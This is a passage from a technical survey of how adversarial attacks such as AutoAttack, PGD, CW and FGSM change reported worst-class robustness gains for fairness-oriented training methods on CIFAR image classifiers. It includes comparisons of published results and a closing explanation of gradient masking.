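|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
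| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

For the first two networks, the claimed robustness was about 3 points too high, and APGD-T alone came within 0.3 points of the full result. The other three show why AutoAttack includes several kinds of attack. APGD-CE was nearly useless against Atzmon and colleagues' network. FAB-T defeated no images on Xiao and colleagues' network, where Square Attack was the strongest. On Wang and Zhang's network, the four attacks together defeated 217 more images than the best one alone.

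APGD-T was the most reliable single attack. Robust accuracy under APGD-T was never more than 12 points above that under the best attack on the same network. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB-T, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD-CE.

These results are averages, but they also limit the worst-class scores, because the lowest of ten class accuracies cannot exceed their average. The Wang and Zhang network's worst-class robust accuracy is therefore at most 26.93%, about 40 points below the average claimed in its paper.

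### How tight the bound is

A class's score under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. One network in the re-test, trained on handwritten digits, came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so that bound was at most 0.64 points too high. Proofs this tight are not available for the usual CIFAR networks.

The bound may be looser on datasets with many classes, because APGD-T and FAB-T try only nine target classes per image. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 199 on Tiny-ImageNet. The targets depend on the network's logits, so they can differ from image to image. APGD-CE and Square Attack can still cause an image to be misclassified as any wrong class.

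This limit probably has little effect on most CIFAR-100 images. Benz and colleagues found that most errors were between classes in the same group of five, and nine targets are enough to include the other four classes in the group. But the limit could still matter for a class that resembles many others, even if the average hardly changes. Checking the weakest classes takes little computation. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 has a worst-10% robust accuracy of 5.6% on CIFAR-100, so 56 of the 1,000 images in those classes are still classified correctly under attack. Trying the remaining 90 targets on these 56 images takes 5,040 runs of APGD, compared with up to 90,000 for the standard nine targets on the full test set.

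Standard AutoAttack does not work on a classifier that only decides whether a face is smiling, because the DLR loss needs at least three logits and its targeted form needs at least four. With fewer than ten classes, the evaluator also has to reduce the number of target classes. The difference between two logits can replace DLR as the loss, but it depends on their scale, and a paper that uses it should say that the evaluation was not standard AutoAttack.

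### Defences that need a different attack

Some networks add noise or make other random choices while classifying, so they can classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For these defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step and used untargeted losses. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the error. In all nine tests on randomised networks, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points. An evaluator who reports class accuracies for such a network should average them over several runs, as Croce and Hein did for overall accuracy.

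RobustBench excludes randomised networks, networks whose gradients are generally zero, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input, for example to clean up an image before classifying it. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test is reliable for all of them. They call for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence.

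Even a network that meets RobustBench's conditions can need testing beyond standard AutoAttack. The network of Xiao and colleagues had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Square Attack had been much more effective than the gradient-based attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. This case led them to add the warning.

### What a run costs and what to cut

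On a single V100 GPU, Croce and colleagues took 11.8 hours to run AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, a larger network than a ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 took only 6.6 hours, although it is deeper, because fewer of its images were left for the later attacks. For the same reason, strong classes take up more of the running time than weak ones. Randomness in the attacks hardly matters on average. Across four random seeds, the CIFAR-10 result had a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or about two images.

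Many researchers save time by testing fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024, which would be about 100 per class on a ten-class dataset or ten per class on a 100-class dataset. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and leaves out FAB. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. That difference may be acceptable for average accuracy, but a quarter of the CIFAR-100 test set has only about 25 images per class, so one image changes its class's accuracy by about 4 points.

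When measuring class accuracies, it is usually better to run fewer attacks than to test fewer images. *Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack adds, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table compares a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained on attacked images with a network whose defence relies on misleading gradients. Success rates are percentages, and queries are the average number of forward and backward passes per image.

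| Attacks run | Success, adversarially trained | Queries | Success, misleading gradients | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 38.8 | 186 | 64.3 | 142 |
| + APGD-T | 41.4 | 1,260 | 75.6 | 629 |
| + FAB-T | 41.4 | 2,859 | 75.6 | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 41.4 | 5,792 | 86.5 | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained network, the last two attacks used 78% of the queries and defeated no further images, so they did not change any class's accuracy. The first two attacks alone could have tested about 4,600 images with the queries that all four needed for 1,000. On the other network, Square Attack defeated another 109 images, and leaving it out would have made the network look much more robust.

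Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is not justified for networks without misleading gradients. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a new training method produces misleading gradients. A sensible compromise is to run APGD-CE and APGD-T on the full test set, then Square Attack on a sample of the examples in each class that withstand both. If Square Attack defeats more than a few of these, the full sequence is necessary. Melis and colleagues also write that APGD-T tries ten targets, but their query counts are too low for ten and fit the nine that Croce and Hein specify.

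### RobustBench and stronger attacks

RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard for the 8/255 budget, the newest from 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best network reached 75.28%, up from 66.56% for the leader in 2021.

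The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy with and without an attack, its type, its publication, and whether the researchers used extra training data, but it doesn't list accuracy for each class. Many of the networks are available for download, so anyone can compute those figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet evaluations are much less useful for this because they use 5,000 images for 1,000 classes, an average of five per class.

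Croce and colleagues analysed class accuracies once, in the paper that introduced the benchmark. They ran APGD-T with three targets and 20 steps on the whole test set, and the results were within half a point of the full evaluation on average. Networks with higher average robust accuracy tended to have a lower relative standard deviation between classes, which is the same as the NSD. The deer class lost an unusual amount of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks, so its weakness depends partly on how the attacker may change the image.

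They also found that MART had a higher NSD than other methods with similar average robustness. In Tian and colleagues' PGD results, MART had a lower NSD than both standard adversarial training and TRADES. The two studies used different networks as well as different attacks, so this reversal does not establish that PGD understated MART's unevenness, but it is a good reason to repeat the comparison on the same networks.

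RobustBench's leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For the top three CIFAR-10 networks in 2021, researchers had added MultiTargeted, another attack that tries several wrong classes in turn. It lowered the results from 66.58% to 66.56%, from 65.88% to 65.87%, and from 64.64% to 64.58%. The largest drop is six images, which could lower one class's accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The stronger attack therefore hardly changed the results for adversarially trained networks without unusual defences. Much larger reductions, like the 11 points for the network of Xiao and colleagues, come from attacks adapted to an unusual defence. Programs that search automatically for such attacks have also lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did on some defences.

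Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune consistently beat it on many networks for similar computation. RobustBench has not replaced AutoAttack, although its package page invites better attacks and adaptive evaluations. A paper that claims a gain for the worst class should therefore report the full AutoAttack result for every class. It should also add an adaptive attack if the training method changes how the network computes its outputs or if Square Attack does unexpectedly well in any class.

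## How reported gains change with the attack

A reported gain for the worst class is the difference between two networks' scores under an attack. Both scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower one much more than the other. The gain can therefore shrink, grow or change sign when the evaluator switches attacks.

### One gain under four attacks

*FERD* (September 2025) reports an unusually large gain for the worst class. Its method, also called FERD, distills robustness from a teacher whose training data are unavailable, so a generator network supplies synthetic images for training the student. Earlier methods of this kind generate equal numbers of images for all classes. FERD attacks the synthetic images with 20-step PGD, measures the teacher's margin on each one, and then generates more images of the classes with low average margins. On CIFAR-10, the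 sampling probability for cats reached 0.314, about three times an equal share.

FERD also changes the direction of the training attacks. The FERD paper reports that attacks could push a student towards some wrong classes much more easily than towards others. The method therefore trains the generator to avoid images whose fragile features point to only a few classes, and adds a term to the training attack that spreads the teacher's output more evenly over the classes.

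The abstract reports worst-class gains of 15.1% under FGSM and 6.4% under AutoAttack, both meaning percentage points, for a MobileNet-v2 student on CIFAR-10. The strongest competing method under both attacks is DFHL, a data-free method that trains on synthetic images for which the teacher's output is uncertain. The table shows worst-class accuracy in per cent and the gains in percentage points.

| | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
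|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERD | 66.8 | 50.8 | 36.7 | 31.9 | 20.1 |
| DFHL | 50.6 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 27.4 | 13.7 |
| Gain over DFHL | 16.2 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

A simple identity connects any two of these gains. For a new method and a fixed rival,

gain under attack B = gain under attack A − ( the new method's drop from A to B − the rival's drop from A to B )

From FGSM to AutoAttack, worst-class robustness drops by 30.7 points for FERD and 22.0 points for DFHL. FERD drops 8.7 points more, so its lead over DFHL shrinks from 15.1 points to 6.4. This calculation is only arithmetic, and it holds even if the worst class changes between attacks. It is useful because it draws attention to the drops, which papers rarely discuss.

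The identity also applies to the step from unaltered images to FGSM. FERD's worst-class accuracy was already 16.2 points ahead without an attack, and FGSM reduced that lead by only 1.1 points. A gain of this size under FGSM could therefore come mostly from better accuracy on unaltered images.

Whether FERD's gain over DFHL is smaller under AutoAttack than under FGSM depends on the measure. The gain falls by more than half in points, from 15.1 to 6.4, but rises slightly as a proportion of DFHL's score, from 42% (15.1/35.7) to 47% (6.4/13.7). FERD has 23% fewer failures than DFHL under FGSM but only 7% fewer under AutoAttack. The difference in points is the safest to quote, as long as both scores appear beside it.

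The proportions help show whether FERD's gain came only from resisting a weak attack. FERD's AutoAttack score is 39.6% of its FGSM score, compared with 38.4% for DFHL, so FERD lost more points mainly because its FGSM score was higher. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as DFHL's, its gain under AutoAttack would have been 5.8 points instead of 6.4.

Under PGD, FERD keeps 72% of its FGSM score while DFHL keeps 95%, so FERD's gain over DFHL shrinks to 2.7 points. From PGD to AutoAttack, DFHL loses a larger proportion of its score than FERD does, and the gain grows again. A reader who saw only the FGSM and PGD columns might conclude that a stronger attack would eliminate the gain.

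### The same method in other settings

The 15.1 points come from one student network on one dataset. The next table shows FERD's lead over the best rival in all four settings in the main text, using worst-class accuracy for CIFAR-10 and worst-10% accuracy for CIFAR-100.

| Student and dataset | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
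| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

FERD leads in all 16 cells, but its median lead is only 2.7 points. *FERD* states in its list of contributions that worst-class robust accuracy improved by 15.1% over the best existing methods, without naming the attack or the network. That figure is the largest of the 16 leads and was measured with the weakest attack.

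The last row shows the opposite pattern from the others. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, FERD is almost level with its best rival under FGSM, PGD and CW, but clearly ahead under AutoAttack, with 4.4% compared with 1.7%. Testing with only the three weaker attacks would have missed this gain. With a MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-100, FERD's lead under AutoAttack could not have exceeded 1.9 percentage points, because FERD itself scores only 1.9%. Four of its five rivals score zero.

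These leads are hard to compare across attacks because the best rival is not always the same method. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best rival is a method called Fast under FGSM and PGD, CMI under CW, and DFHL under AutoAttack. The identity does not apply when the rival changes. The lead over Fast falls from 3.1 points under FGSM to 2.0 under AutoAttack, and the lead over DFHL falls from 5.8 to 1.1. The lead over the best rival falls from 3.1 to 1.1, but the first figure is the lead over Fast and the second is the lead over DFHL.

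None of the five methods compared with FERD pays special attention to weak classes, so the comparison does not show how FERD would perform against another data-free method that aims for fairness. Four of the five were also not designed for robustness, so PGD examples were added to their training.

The experiments that remove parts of FERD use only PGD, so they don't show which part of the method produces the gain under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Without the extra images of weak classes, the ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy under PGD falls from 38.6% to 34.6%, below both Fast (37.0%) and DFHL (36.9%). With the extra images but neither of the two changes aimed at the direction of attacks, it is 36.2%, still below both. FERD's lead under PGD therefore depends on combining the extra images with at least one of the other changes.

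### Changes of order among fairness methods

Zhao and colleagues provide a broader comparison of eleven training methods under four attacks, using the original training data. Their own method is anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD). RSLAD and AdaAD also use robustness distillation but do not treat classes differently. Fair-ARD gives more weight to classes whose images PGD can fool in few steps, and BAT is the balance adversarial training mentioned earlier. The table gives worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with 20 steps for PGD and 30 for CW. AA is AutoAttack.

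| Method | ResNet-18: FGSM | PGD | CW | AA | MobileNet-v2: FGSM | PGD | CW | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.7 | 21.0 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| TRADES | 36.6 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| RSLAD | 34.7 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 34.3 | 28.2 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| AdaAD | 34.8 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 24.7 | 33.7 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| FRL | 37.1 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 28.1 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
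| BAT | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| CFA | 36.8 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 32.2 | 28.1 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| WAT | 39.6 | 35.8 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 39.7 | 34.7 | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| DAFA | 39.8 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 29.0 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 29.5 | 28.0 |
| Fair-ARD | 38.5 | 29.9 | 28.3 | 25.1 | 38.6 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 27.6 |
| ABSLD | 40.5 | 36.5 | 32.8 | 31.0 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 30.3 |

The two most common baselines rank differently under FGSM and AutoAttack on the MobileNet-v2. Standard adversarial training leads TRADES by 3.0 points under FGSM but trails it by 3.6 under AutoAttack, because its score drops by 16.1 points and TRADES's by only 9.5. The lead also changes between PGD, where standard training is 2.3 points behind, and CW, where it is 0.6 ahead. On the ResNet-18, TRADES leads by at least 7 points under every attack.

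On the ResNet-18, whether Fair-ARD or TRADES has the higher worst-class robustness also depends on the attack. Fair-ARD is ahead by 1.9 points under FGSM and 1.2 under CW, but behind by 0.5 under PGD and 0.8 under AutoAttack. CW and PGD are both respectable iterative attacks, so a paper could present Fair-ARD as better or worse than TRADES by choosing between them.

Fair-ARD compares less favorably with RSLAD. On ResNet-18, it leads by 3.8 points under FGSM, 1.4 under PGD and 1.3 under CW, but trails by 0.4 under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of Fair-ARD built directly on RSLAD, where reweighting the classes made almost no difference to worst-class accuracy. This version scored 27.4% under CW, compared with 27.0% for plain RSLAD, and 25.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.5%.

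Eleven methods make 55 pairs per network, or 110 for both. FGSM reverses the AutoAttack order in 15 of these pairs, CW in 12, and PGD in 8. On CIFAR-100, using worst-10% accuracy, the FGSM and AutoAttack orders differ in 12 of 110 pairs. Weak attacks therefore order most pairs correctly here, mainly because the methods in many pairs differ widely in accuracy. But researchers usually want to compare a new method with its closest competitors, and those pairs are the most likely to change order.

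On the ResNet-18, CFA leads FRL by 1.6 points under PGD but trails it by 1.4 under AutoAttack. CFA's gain over TRADES shrinks from 2.9 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack, while FRL's grows from 1.3 to 2.2.

### A lead that grows, and then one that shrinks

ABSLD ranks first under every attack in the CIFAR-10 table, and also on CIFAR-100. Its lead over the best rival varies, and the following table gives it in points.

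| Network and dataset | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the training method's lead over its rival is about twice as large under AutoAttack as under FGSM. On CIFAR-100, the lead is smaller under AutoAttack in absolute terms, although on MobileNet-v2 it is larger relative to the rival's score (67% under AutoAttack, 38% under FGSM). A stronger attack can therefore increase or reduce the same method's lead depending on the dataset, even when the same researchers run the tests.

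Most of these leads are small because the best competing method is usually another fairness method, so their size depends partly on which methods the researchers chose to test. If Zhao and colleagues had left WAT and DAFA out of the ResNet-18 comparison on CIFAR-10, ABSLD's lead would have been 2.0, 3.2, 2.4 and 2.9 points under the four attacks, without any change to the network.

Because ABSLD builds on RSLAD, its gain over RSLAD is a better indication of what the class-specific labels contribute. The gain is 5.8, 8.0, 5.8 and 5.5 points under the four attacks on the ResNet-18, and 7.1, 7.5, 6.2 and 6.4 points on the MobileNet-v2. These gains vary little with the attack, so the evidence that ABSLD improves on RSLAD is stronger than the evidence that it beats WAT or DAFA.

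Zhao and colleagues also combined ABSLD with class weights and class budgets. This raised the ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy by another 3.5 points under CW and another 4.0 points, to 35.0%, under AutoAttack. Average accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.1 points. They tested this version only with CW and AutoAttack, which are more informative than FGSM and PGD.

A weaker attack can hide more than half of a gain. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting temperatures during training, instead of fixing them by hand, raised worst-class robustness by 3.0 points under CW and by 6.6 under AutoAttack. The gain was larger under AutoAttack because switching from CW to AutoAttack lowered worst-class robustness by 5.4 points with fixed temperatures and by only 1.8 with adjusted ones.

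### WAT's lead and its weighting parameter

WAT raises a class's weight in the loss according to how badly the network has done on that class over all earlier passes through the training data. The parameter η controls how strongly the weights respond. *WAT* compares the method with four others under 100-step PGD, CW and AutoAttack. The table shows WAT's gains in worst-class accuracy, in points, for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

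| Rival | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 11.4 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| FRL, weights and budgets | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Cost-sensitive learning is the best rival under all three attacks, so the shrinking lead in the last row is not due to a change of rival. Between PGD and AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy drops by 6.5 points for WAT and 4.6 for cost-sensitive learning, which leaves WAT ahead by 0.9 points, or nine test images. WAT's gain over TRADES also falls but remains large. Under AutoAttack, WAT still leads cost-sensitive learning by 5.7 points in average accuracy, so it remains the better method overall in this comparison.

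With the larger WideResNet-34-10, WAT leads its best rival by 2.0 points under PGD, 1.2 under CW and 1.3 under AutoAttack. The lead looks stable from CW to AutoAttack only because the best rival changes from FRL with weights and budgets to cost-sensitive learning. WAT's lead over FRL is 2.0, 1.2 and 2.1 points under PGD, CW and AutoAttack, and its lead over cost-sensitive learning is 2.7, 2.6 and 1.3.

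The choice of attack also affects which value of η looks best. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 on the ResNet-18 increases worst-class accuracy by 0.9 points under PGD and 1.0 under AutoAttack, but lowers it by 0.8 under CW. Average accuracy falls by 1.0 points under PGD, 2.1 under AutoAttack and 2.2 under CW. The main comparison uses η = 0.1. Using 0.5 instead could have increased WAT's lead over cost-sensitive learning in worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.9 points to 1.9, but with lower average accuracy.

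On CIFAR-100, WAT leads by one point under each attack. That is a single image, so its agreement across attacks is weak evidence.

### Starting networks and fine-tuning

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* introduces FAAL, which recalculates the class weights for every batch. It picks the weights that maximize the current loss within a set distance of equal weights, then trains on that weighted loss. FAAL can fine-tune an already robust network in two passes through the training data. In the paper's comparison, FRL ran for 80 passes.

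Both methods start from the same four WideResNet-34-10 networks. One of these was trained with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also makes small worst-case changes to the network's weights during training. The left half of the table gives the starting networks' worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The right half gives FAAL's lead over FRL after fine-tuning, in points. FRL uses a fairness margin of 5 points here.

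| Starting network | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | FAAL's lead: PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.9 | 28.3 | 24.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| TRADES | 27.1 | 24.8 | 23.2 | −0.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| MART | 32.5 | 25.7 | 22.0 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| TRADES with AWP | 28.8 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

The two earlier studies that disagreed about how evenly MART protects different classes had tested different networks. Here, the same MART network has the highest worst-class robustness of the four under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. It leads TRADES by 5.4 points under PGD but trails it by 1.2 under AutoAttack. PGD therefore seriously overstates worst-class robustness, at least for this network.

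PGD can make an improvement look too small when it overestimates the baseline's robustness more than the improved network's. Fine-tuning the MART network with FAAL raises worst-class accuracy by 5.3 points under PGD and by 12.0 under AutoAttack. For a network from standard training, the gains are 7.7 points under PGD and 11.3 under AutoAttack. In both cases, the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack scores was larger before fine-tuning than after.

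FAAL's lead over FRL shows no consistent trend across attacks. Starting from standard training, FAAL is slightly behind under PGD but clearly ahead under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the two methods differ by 1.9 points under CW but by at most 0.1 under AutoAttack. The researchers suggest that FRL does well there because it builds on TRADES.

Whether a stronger attack removes or widens a reported lead can depend on the starting network. Under PGD, a version of FAAL that adds AWP during fine-tuning scores higher than FRL in all four rows. With a TRADES starting network, its lead is 2.7 points under PGD, 2.3 under CW and zero under AutoAttack, where both methods score 35.4%. With a MART starting network, its lead grows from 2.0 points under PGD to 4.7 under AutoAttack.

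### Cells that deserve a second look

Reporting several attacks in a table also lets readers check it for consistency. AutoAttack should normally give the lowest score, because its targeted attack is usually stronger than a short run of PGD or CW. In Zhao and colleagues' four CIFAR tables, the average under AutoAttack is below the average under CW for 41 of the 44 robust networks. The exceptions, all on CIFAR-10, are BAT on both architectures and CFA on the MobileNet-v2.

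For BAT on the ResNet-18, average accuracy is 47.49% under CW and 48.18% under AutoAttack. If both figures describe the same saved network, it classified at least 69 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack but not under CW. That is possible because this CW attack is not part of AutoAttack. For CFA on the MobileNet-v2, the number is at least 206 images, which is harder to believe for an adversarially trained network. Such differences could also come from evaluating two different saved networks, changing AutoAttack's settings or miscopying a figure. CFA's three AutoAttack entries on the MobileNet-v2 (50.68%, 23.9% and an NSD of 0.331) are almost the same as RSLAD's (50.67%, 23.9% and 0.333), which could be a mix-up or a coincidence.

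Whatever the cause, the lower score is the better upper bound if the CW figure is correct, so BAT's worst-class accuracy on the MobileNet-v2 should count as at most 21.6%, not the 23.4% in the AutoAttack column. BAT is 1.3 points ahead of TRADES in the AutoAttack column, but 0.5 points behind when the methods are compared by their lowest scores.

Repeated numbers are another sign of possible error. Fair-ARD's average and worst-class accuracy under PGD are 50.91% and 29.9% for both the ResNet-18 and the MobileNet-v2, although the two networks' results differ under every other attack. In *FERD*'s CIFAR-100 table, DFHL's average accuracy and NSD for the ResNet-18 are 30.54% and 0.449 under both CW and FGSM. At least one entry in each matching pair is probably wrong, so any change in ranking that depends on one of them should not be relied on until someone repeats the test.

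Worst-10% accuracy on CIFAR-100 covers 1,000 test images, so every value should be a multiple of 0.1%, but the same table lists 11.08% for FERD's MobileNet-v2 under PGD. It also lists 1.0% for DFHL under CW, compared with 8.0% under FGSM and 6.7% under PGD. DFHL's average on that network is unremarkable, so the 1.0% may be a typo. The low value doesn't affect FERD's lead in that column, because another rival scores 9.1%.

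Two iterative attacks can give very different accuracies even when every entry in a table is correct. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, average accuracy never falls by more than 2.9 points from CW to AutoAttack. For the twelve students in *FERD*'s CIFAR-10 table, it falls by between 5.8 and 24.1 points. The largest drop is for a MobileNet-v2 trained with DeepInv, from 39.47% to 15.40%. PGD and CW scores are very loose upper bounds on the robust accuracy of networks like these, so they should carry little weight in a comparison. The reasons the bounds are loose need separate testing.

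### Patterns that hold across papers

The most consistent result is that fairness methods achieve higher worst-class robustness than plain TRADES on CIFAR-10. In Zhao and colleagues' tables, FRL, WAT and DAFA outperform it on both networks under all four attacks, with gains under AutoAttack of 2.2 to 3.6 points on the ResNet-18 and 5.2 to 6.3 on the MobileNet-v2. *WAT* and *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* also report gains over TRADES for WAT and FRL under each of their attacks. The size of the gain varies widely between papers, partly because their TRADES baselines differ.

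This does not hold on CIFAR-100. On the MobileNet-v2, DAFA's worst-10% accuracy is 0.8 to 1.5 points lower than that of TRADES under all four of Zhao and colleagues' attacks. On the ResNet-18, WAT is 0.4 points below TRADES under FGSM and 0.6 points above it under AutoAttack.

The newly proposed method also usually ranks first whichever attack is used. FERD and ABSLD each lead in all 16 combinations of attack, network and dataset in their CIFAR tables, and WAT leads in all nine of its own. The exception is FAAL without AWP, which FRL beats in some columns. New methods lead partly because researchers can tune their own method and choose its rivals. When other researchers test an earlier winner, it no longer comes first. For example, WAT trails FRL by 1.1 points under AutoAttack on Zhao and colleagues' MobileNet-v2.

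Reported gains shrink under a stronger attack in some cases and grow in others. FERD's lead shrinks from FGSM to AutoAttack in three settings and grows in one. ABSLD's lead grows on CIFAR-10 and shrinks on CIFAR-100. WAT's lead over cost-sensitive learning shrinks from PGD to AutoAttack, and FAAL's lead over FRL grows for two of the four starting networks. Readers therefore cannot estimate a gain under AutoAttack by adjusting the gain under FGSM or PGD by a fixed amount.

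PGD agrees with AutoAttack more often than FGSM does in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tables, but it is not a safe substitute. Besides MART's 5.4-point lead over TRADES, *FERD*'s CIFAR-10 table contains a 5.7-point lead under PGD that reverses under AutoAttack. On MobileNet-v2, Fast leads CMI under PGD (30.4% against 24.7%) but trails it under AutoAttack (6.9% against 7.6%). Many published worst-class leads are smaller than 5.7 points.

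Comparisons across papers cannot isolate the effect of an attack unless the papers test the same networks. *DAFA* tests its CIFAR-10 networks with adaptive auto attack (A³), which adapts its starting points and stops attacking images when success seems unlikely. DAFA's worst-class accuracy under this attack is 30.5%, about two points above WAT's 28.6%. In Zhao and colleagues' AutoAttack results for the same type of network, DAFA is 0.5 points below WAT. The two papers trained their networks separately and selected them differently, so the attack may have nothing to do with the change. Running both attacks on both papers' saved networks would show whether it does.

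## Why a gain can depend on the attack, and how to check

Under any attack, a class's score is its true robust accuracy plus the share of its images that are vulnerable but that the attack failed to defeat. When researchers test a new method and a baseline with the same attack, therefore,

measured gain = true gain + ( share missed on the new network − share missed on the baseline )

Suppose that in both networks 300 of the 1,000 cat images are robust and 700 are vulnerable. If the attack misses 10% of the vulnerable images on the baseline and 25% on the new network, the scores are 37.0% and 47.5%. The new method appears to gain 10.5 points even though it protects no more images than the baseline.

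### Gradient masking

The best-known cause of such misses is gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that follows directly from how a defence works. Some of these defences included operations with no usable gradient, some made random choices, and some ran such long computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

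Standard adversarial training was one of the two defences without this problem. Most fairness methods are variants of it and add no randomness or non-differentiable operations, so the crude kinds of gradient masking are unlikely. But changes to the labels or the loss can still produce a network whose gradients cause some attacks to miss adversarial examples.

### When cross-entropy points the wrong way

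Croce and Hein give a formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which we can rearrange as

∇ₓL = the sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · ( ∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y )

Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's logit, weighted by its probability pᵢ. Attacks can fail when these probabilities are tiny or too similar.

Take a cat picture with logits of 30 for cat, 10 for dog and 0 for ship. An attacker can change one pixel value by a, measured in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8. The logits then become

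cat = 30 − 3a, dog = 10 − 0.4a, ship = 0

The probability of "dog" is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the exact cross-entropy gradient is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is positive, so the attack should raise a. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its small size would not matter in exact arithmetic. But in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that comes from the cat logit becomes zero. Only the part from the dog logit remains, and it is negative. Starting from the original picture, PGD therefore lowers a to −8, where the logits are 54, 13.2 and 0, and the network is even more confident in "cat".

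The CW loss is the dog logit minus the cat logit, and its gradient is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. An attack that uses this loss raises a to 8, where the logits are 6, 6.8 and 0, and the network predicts "dog". Dividing all the logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy also gives the right direction, with a gradient of about 0.04.

Small logits cause a different problem. With logits of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, "dog" accounts for 55% of the probability on wrong classes and "ship" for 45%. The cross-entropy attack then pushes the input towards both classes at once and may reach neither. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the share for "dog" to 88%, so the attack concentrates on the easier target.

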